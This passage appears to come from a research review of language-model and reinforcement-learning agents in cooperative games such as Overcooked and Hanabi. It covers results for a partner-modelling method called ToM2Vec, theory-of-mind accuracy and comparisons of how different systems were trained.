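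Training also helped the agent cooperate with models it hadn't trained with. With GPT-5.4 as a partner, it averaged 17.3 points more in Overcooked than the untrained Qwen model. The partner's ability made a much larger difference, since replacing an untrained Qwen partner with GPT-5.4 added about 72 points.

The researchers asked the agent about its partner as well. In each case it had six options, so guessing would have given 16.7%.

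| Question | Before training | Prompt to consider the partner | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the partner believe you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 40.0% | 52.3% |
| What is the partner trying to do? | 53.0% | 55.0% | 62.3% |
| What will the partner do next? | 55.3% | 56.3% | 64.0% |

ToM2Vec improved both literal and functional theory of mind, while the prompt barely improved either. On a false-belief test, in which one player moves ingredients that another has hidden in cupboards, ToM2Vec raised accuracy from 74% to 88%. But the majority vote also reached 88%, so the gain on this test could come from either better theory of mind or more reasoning.

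To check what the vectors contain, the researchers compared vectors from the partner's real situation with vectors from a different kitchen or from a partner that wanted to sabotage the work. The vectors from the real situation made the partner's actual reasoning easiest to predict in 98.6% of cases. This shows that the vectors carry relevant information, but a different kitchen changes much more than the partner's mind, so that comparison doesn't isolate information about what the partner is thinking.

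Training may also have taught the agent more about the game, because its partner's thoughts include ordinary plans for making soup. One could test this by training another copy of the agent to predict its own later reasoning in the same positions. If that copy improved as much, learning about partners would not be the main cause of the improvement.

Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test an RL agent, but the PPO agents from 2019 averaged about 186 in self-play in the same three kitchens, compared with 106.7 for ToM2Vec. The rules differ slightly, since the newer version requires a player to start the pot, but in both versions the agent chooses every step itself. The small language model lacked the route-finding code that helped many other language-model agents.

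### What hybrids do to the comparison

Because these systems don't divide neatly into "language-model agents" and "RL agents", the table lists separately some of the features that those labels usually combine.

| System | Reads the game as text | Practice on the game | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo in Guandan | Yes | Only its move-scoring tool | Game results, for the tool |
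| Qwen3-4B with HanabiRewards | Yes | Rated positions from o3's games | Moves that o3 rated highly |
| ToM2Vec | Yes | Positions from simulated games | Predicting the partner's thoughts |
| R3D2 | Yes | Self-play | Points in the game |
| Standard PPO agent | No | Self-play | Points in the game |

Any success GPT-4-turbo has in Guandan is partly due to reinforcement learning, and text input may partly explain any success R3D2 has with unfamiliar partners. Once a language model has trained on Hanabi, its score there no longer measures how well it can cooperate on a task it has only read about.

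In Hanabi, the systems trained on points earned in the game still score much higher. The trained Qwen3-4B averaged about 12 and ToM2Vec 11.3, while R3D2 reached at least 20 with up to four players and PPO agents about 24. R3D2 reads text, so text input doesn't prevent an agent from playing well. But these systems also differ in size, memory and amount of practice, so the scores don't show how much each kind of training contributed.

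Researchers could extend the Qwen3-4B experiment by training one copy on o3's ratings and another on final scores, with the same prompts and a similar amount of computation, then testing both with familiar and unfamiliar partners. The copy trained on final scores might play better with itself but develop conventions that unfamiliar partners don't understand, as earlier self-play agents did.
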